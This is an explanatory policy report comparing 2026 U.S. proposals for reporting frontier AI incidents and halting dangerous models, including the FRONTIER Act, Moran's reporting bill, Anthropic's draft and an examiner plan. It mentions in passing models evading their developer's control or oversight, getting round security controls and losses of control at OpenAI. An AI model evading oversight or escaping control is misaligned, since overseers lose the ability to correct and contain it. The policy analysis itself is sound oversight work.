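- what protects a company that reports promptly and in full

These choices depend on one another. A loose definition of the event does little harm if the only consequence is a letter with questions, but a company facing a halt will contest the definition. Definitions can also take years to settle. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that the incidents it covers still had no settled definition four years later. If officials can act before a court has heard the company, their order also needs to expire fairly quickly, because a mistaken one could cost the developer months of sales.

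### Who may halt a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive incident reports, due within 72 hours. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill, unlike California's SB 53, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

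The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This resembles the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues recommend, because the verifier is penalised for missing a danger.

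If the verifier decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then choose to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also do so without a referral. A catastrophic risk has the same scale as in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that "imminent" means "present or impending".

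Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's 16 October account of the bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

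The harm would have to exceed the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, says that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The government could still use the power, because the test is whether a risk is foreseeable, but it would have to persuade a judge that unprecedented harm was close.

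Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Probably the biggest difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce halt a model first and the company challenge the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree beforehand. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from mistakes such as the one Anthropic thinks officials made in June, when the company had to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. It would also delay the government's response if the danger were real.

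The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order like June's might still be lawful if officials gave a different reason for it.

### The argument over state laws

Most objections to the FRONTIER Act concern preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" when an earlier draft was circulating, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

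Advocacy groups object as well. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent Senate leaders their minimum demands, which were binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The FRONTIER Act largely meets the first two demands but not the third.

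According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would override state law only where it replaces it with a federal duty. It would leave general laws alone, so California could probably still have sued OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance. State attorneys general could also request the federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the new rules.

Timing is a bigger weakness. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, but the bill does not delay its override of state law. California might have to stop enforcing SB 53 before anything replaced it. A court could read the ban on "new" duties as leaving existing laws in place, although the sponsors' summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Khan warned that a federal blueprint OpenAI published in June had the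 same gap. Congress could close the gap in the bill by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

### Bills that collect information

On 25 June 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*. It would give developers seven days to report a dangerous capability, whether or not it had caused harm. Capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction would count, as would evidence that a model can speed up AI research in ways with serious security implications. Developers would also have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, thefts of model weights, and serious near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

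Commerce would inform congressional leaders within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent. The bill gives officials no new power to restrict a model. Moran says he wants to ensure the government "has the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). He also wants Commerce to consult developers on the thresholds so the rules don't burden them unnecessarily.

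Moran's bill gives reporting companies more protection than any of the other proposals. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. If OpenAI had revealed its 80 or more losses of control only in such reports, California would have had to learn of them from another source before using them in court.

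The protection may go too far. Officials could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, but ordering a developer to fix a dangerous model seems to be a way of regulating it, so a court would have to decide which clause prevailed. A narrower version could bar fines based on the report while clearly allowing orders to make the model safe.

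Under both House bills, fines would grow each day a developer fails to report a finding, by up to $1 million under the FRONTIER Act and $2 million under Moran's bill. If officials discover one concealed finding in five, deterring concealment in the earlier example of an inspection and a delayed release requires a fine of $800 million, which would take 800 days to accumulate at the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate. Under Moran's bill, a report might bring only written questions. The fine needed would then be $4 million, which would take two days to accumulate at that bill's maximum rate.

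Senators from both parties announced a disclosure bill on 24 September (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. Companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous behaviour, and update this information whenever they released or substantially changed a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce these requirements. The FTC could therefore act against a company that failed to disclose, but it wouldn't have to act in response to an alarming disclosure.

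One objection to giving the job to the FTC is that companies might be wary of its rulemaking, because the agency faces accusations of politicisation. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist cited in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, raised this concern about an earlier transparency bill, but it applies here too. Supporters of a similar House bill argue that users need the information to judge whether to trust a model. Mike Lawler, one of the bill's sponsors, called transparency "the foundation for trust" in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*.

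### Checks that come before any warning

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules covering itself and its competitors. The requirements include independent assessment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also wants "gates", which would require a model to undergo an alignment evaluation before deployment.

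Khan found that nobody would have had the authority to block a model's release under OpenAI's June blueprint. A government body would have evaluated each model, but the developer could have gone ahead with the release if the evaluation ran past a deadline. The blueprint also didn't define "severe risk", although several duties depended on the term. OpenAI argued in the blueprint that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. That fairly answers the charge that it wants to regulate itself, but Congress would have to add the power to block a release.

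Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes placing government examiners inside each frontier developer from the outset, much as the Federal Reserve keeps teams at the largest banks. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, test models against them and inspect each company's practices. The plan covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend $100 million a year on training.

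Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research, and report any major change within four business days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered such a proposal from the group in October.

Senior officials could order an immediate halt in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer would not face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone", but could still be liable for the underlying conduct.

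Examiners would be hard to find, so the plan calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. It would also let private verifiers share the work once there were enough good ones. Developers' fees would then pass through a government fund, and the government would eventually assign one of the two verifiers in each area of risk, as researchers did with Gujarat's auditors. Khan likewise thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

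| Proposal | Event and deadline | Who checks | What can follow | Appeal and end | Protection for a company that reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Safety incident, or verifier's finding of imminent catastrophic risk: 72 hours each | Licensed verifier; Commerce can order extra assessments | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court; 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Confidentiality, but no reduced penalty |
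| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Dangerous capability, incident or near miss: seven days | Commerce can demand records | Commerce informs Congress; no new power over models | Hearing before any fine | No use of the report as evidence, or to regulate or penalise the company |
| Anthropic's draft (no sponsor announced) | Evaluator's finding of imminent risk: 72 hours | Evaluator registered with Commerce | Commerce may ask a judge to halt a model | A judge decides before any halt | None reported |
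| AI Systems Transparency Act (Senate bill) | New or substantially changed model: updated disclosure | FTC | FTC action over missing disclosures | Presumably the FTC's usual procedures | None reported |
| OpenAI's request | Model gets round security controls: "prompt" notice | Independent assessors | Evaluation before deployment | Left to Congress | Left to Congress |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Point set in each framework; four business days for a major change in research automation | Government examiners | Emergency halt or recall; other penalties for non-compliance | 72 hours, then a court; the whole law expires after nine years | No penalty for a truthful disclosure alone |

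### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Moran's bill and the Senate bill also appear not to have moved past introduction. All three will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft.

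Members of Congress have also put forward competing plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

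The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but overriding a veto would still be difficult. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans to override a veto.

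Wiblin thinks incident reporting to Congress might win that much support, which would help a bill like Moran's. Legislators could also attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Committees can already respond to a disclosure by calling a developer's staff to testify under oath, which doesn't require the President's signature.

### One finding under three designs

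Suppose a very large developer concludes that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model has reached the developer's highest cyber threshold. Its staff already use the model internally, and the developer plans to release the model 28 days later, the same interval as for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose also that each design is already law, with its regulations and verifiers in place.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the finding wouldn't be a reportable incident, because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. The developer would have to include any assessment of the risk from internal use in its next quarterly summary, which might not be due until after the release. The verifier could act sooner. If it learned of the finding and decided on day 5 that the risk was imminent, the process could run like this:

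- By day 8, the verifier refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce.
- On day 10, after hearing from the developer, the Secretary issues a provisional order that takes effect at once and blocks the release.
- By day 20, the developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
- By day 50, the Secretary has to decide the case.
- On day 55, the provisional order lapses unless a final one has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

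The developer couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, there could be a halt on day 10 only if a judge had already agreed to it.

But "cannot rule out" is weak evidence of an impending catastrophe, so the verifier might well decide that the risk wasn't imminent. If it found only that the developer's precautions were no longer adequate, it would have to report this within seven days, by day 12. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but unless the Secretary found an imminent risk, the developer could release the model on day 28.

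Moran's bill would probably provide the earliest guaranteed warning. A model would be reportable if it could speed up serious cyberattacks, and any model near the top cyber threshold almost certainly could. The developer would have to tell Commerce by day 7, and might have had to report the model earlier, before anyone questioned whether it had reached the top threshold. Commerce would have until day 37 to inform Congress unless the danger was imminent, so legislators might not hear about the model until nine days after its release. Officials could prepare defences, but would need another law to delay the launch.

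Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, each developer's framework would have to state when it notifies the government and when it stops work. If the framework required notice as soon as the developer couldn't rule out that a model had reached its top threshold, examiners could start testing on day 0. If the examiners disputed whether the safeguards were adequate, the developer would have to pause further development or deployment until the dispute was settled. This pause wouldn't require proof of imminent harm, but an emergency order would. A court would probably want more than a developer's uncertainty before extending an emergency order beyond 72 hours.

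### Wording, missing tests and internal use

A developer could try to avoid each of these triggers by choosing its words carefully. Moran's bill applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a capability exists, so a company might describe its results as inconclusive. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have more reason to argue that its safeguards meant the danger was not imminent. Under the examiners' plan, the key wording would be in the framework, which the company writes but the government must find adequate. A law could reduce the problem by defining the trigger as a result on a named test, or as the developer's failure to show that a model falls below the threshold.

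Not testing would work best as a way to avoid the trigger under Moran's bill, which requires companies to report what they learn but not to run any tests. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to assess dangerous capabilities and follow its own framework, and the verifier could report any failure to do so. A weak test might still satisfy the framework unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were specific. An inspection could reveal that a company had skipped a test, and government examiners could run it themselves.

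All three designs cover models that a company never releases. Moran's bill makes a capability reportable wherever the model is used. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce restrict internal use and requires verifiers to examine it, although the public report is due only at release. The Act also leaves a gap for smaller companies. A developer with $4 billion of revenue over three years wouldn't need a licensed verifier, so if it kept a dangerous model to itself, officials might know only what it chose to put in its quarterly summary. The examiners' plan would cover that developer if it met the plan's much lower spending threshold.
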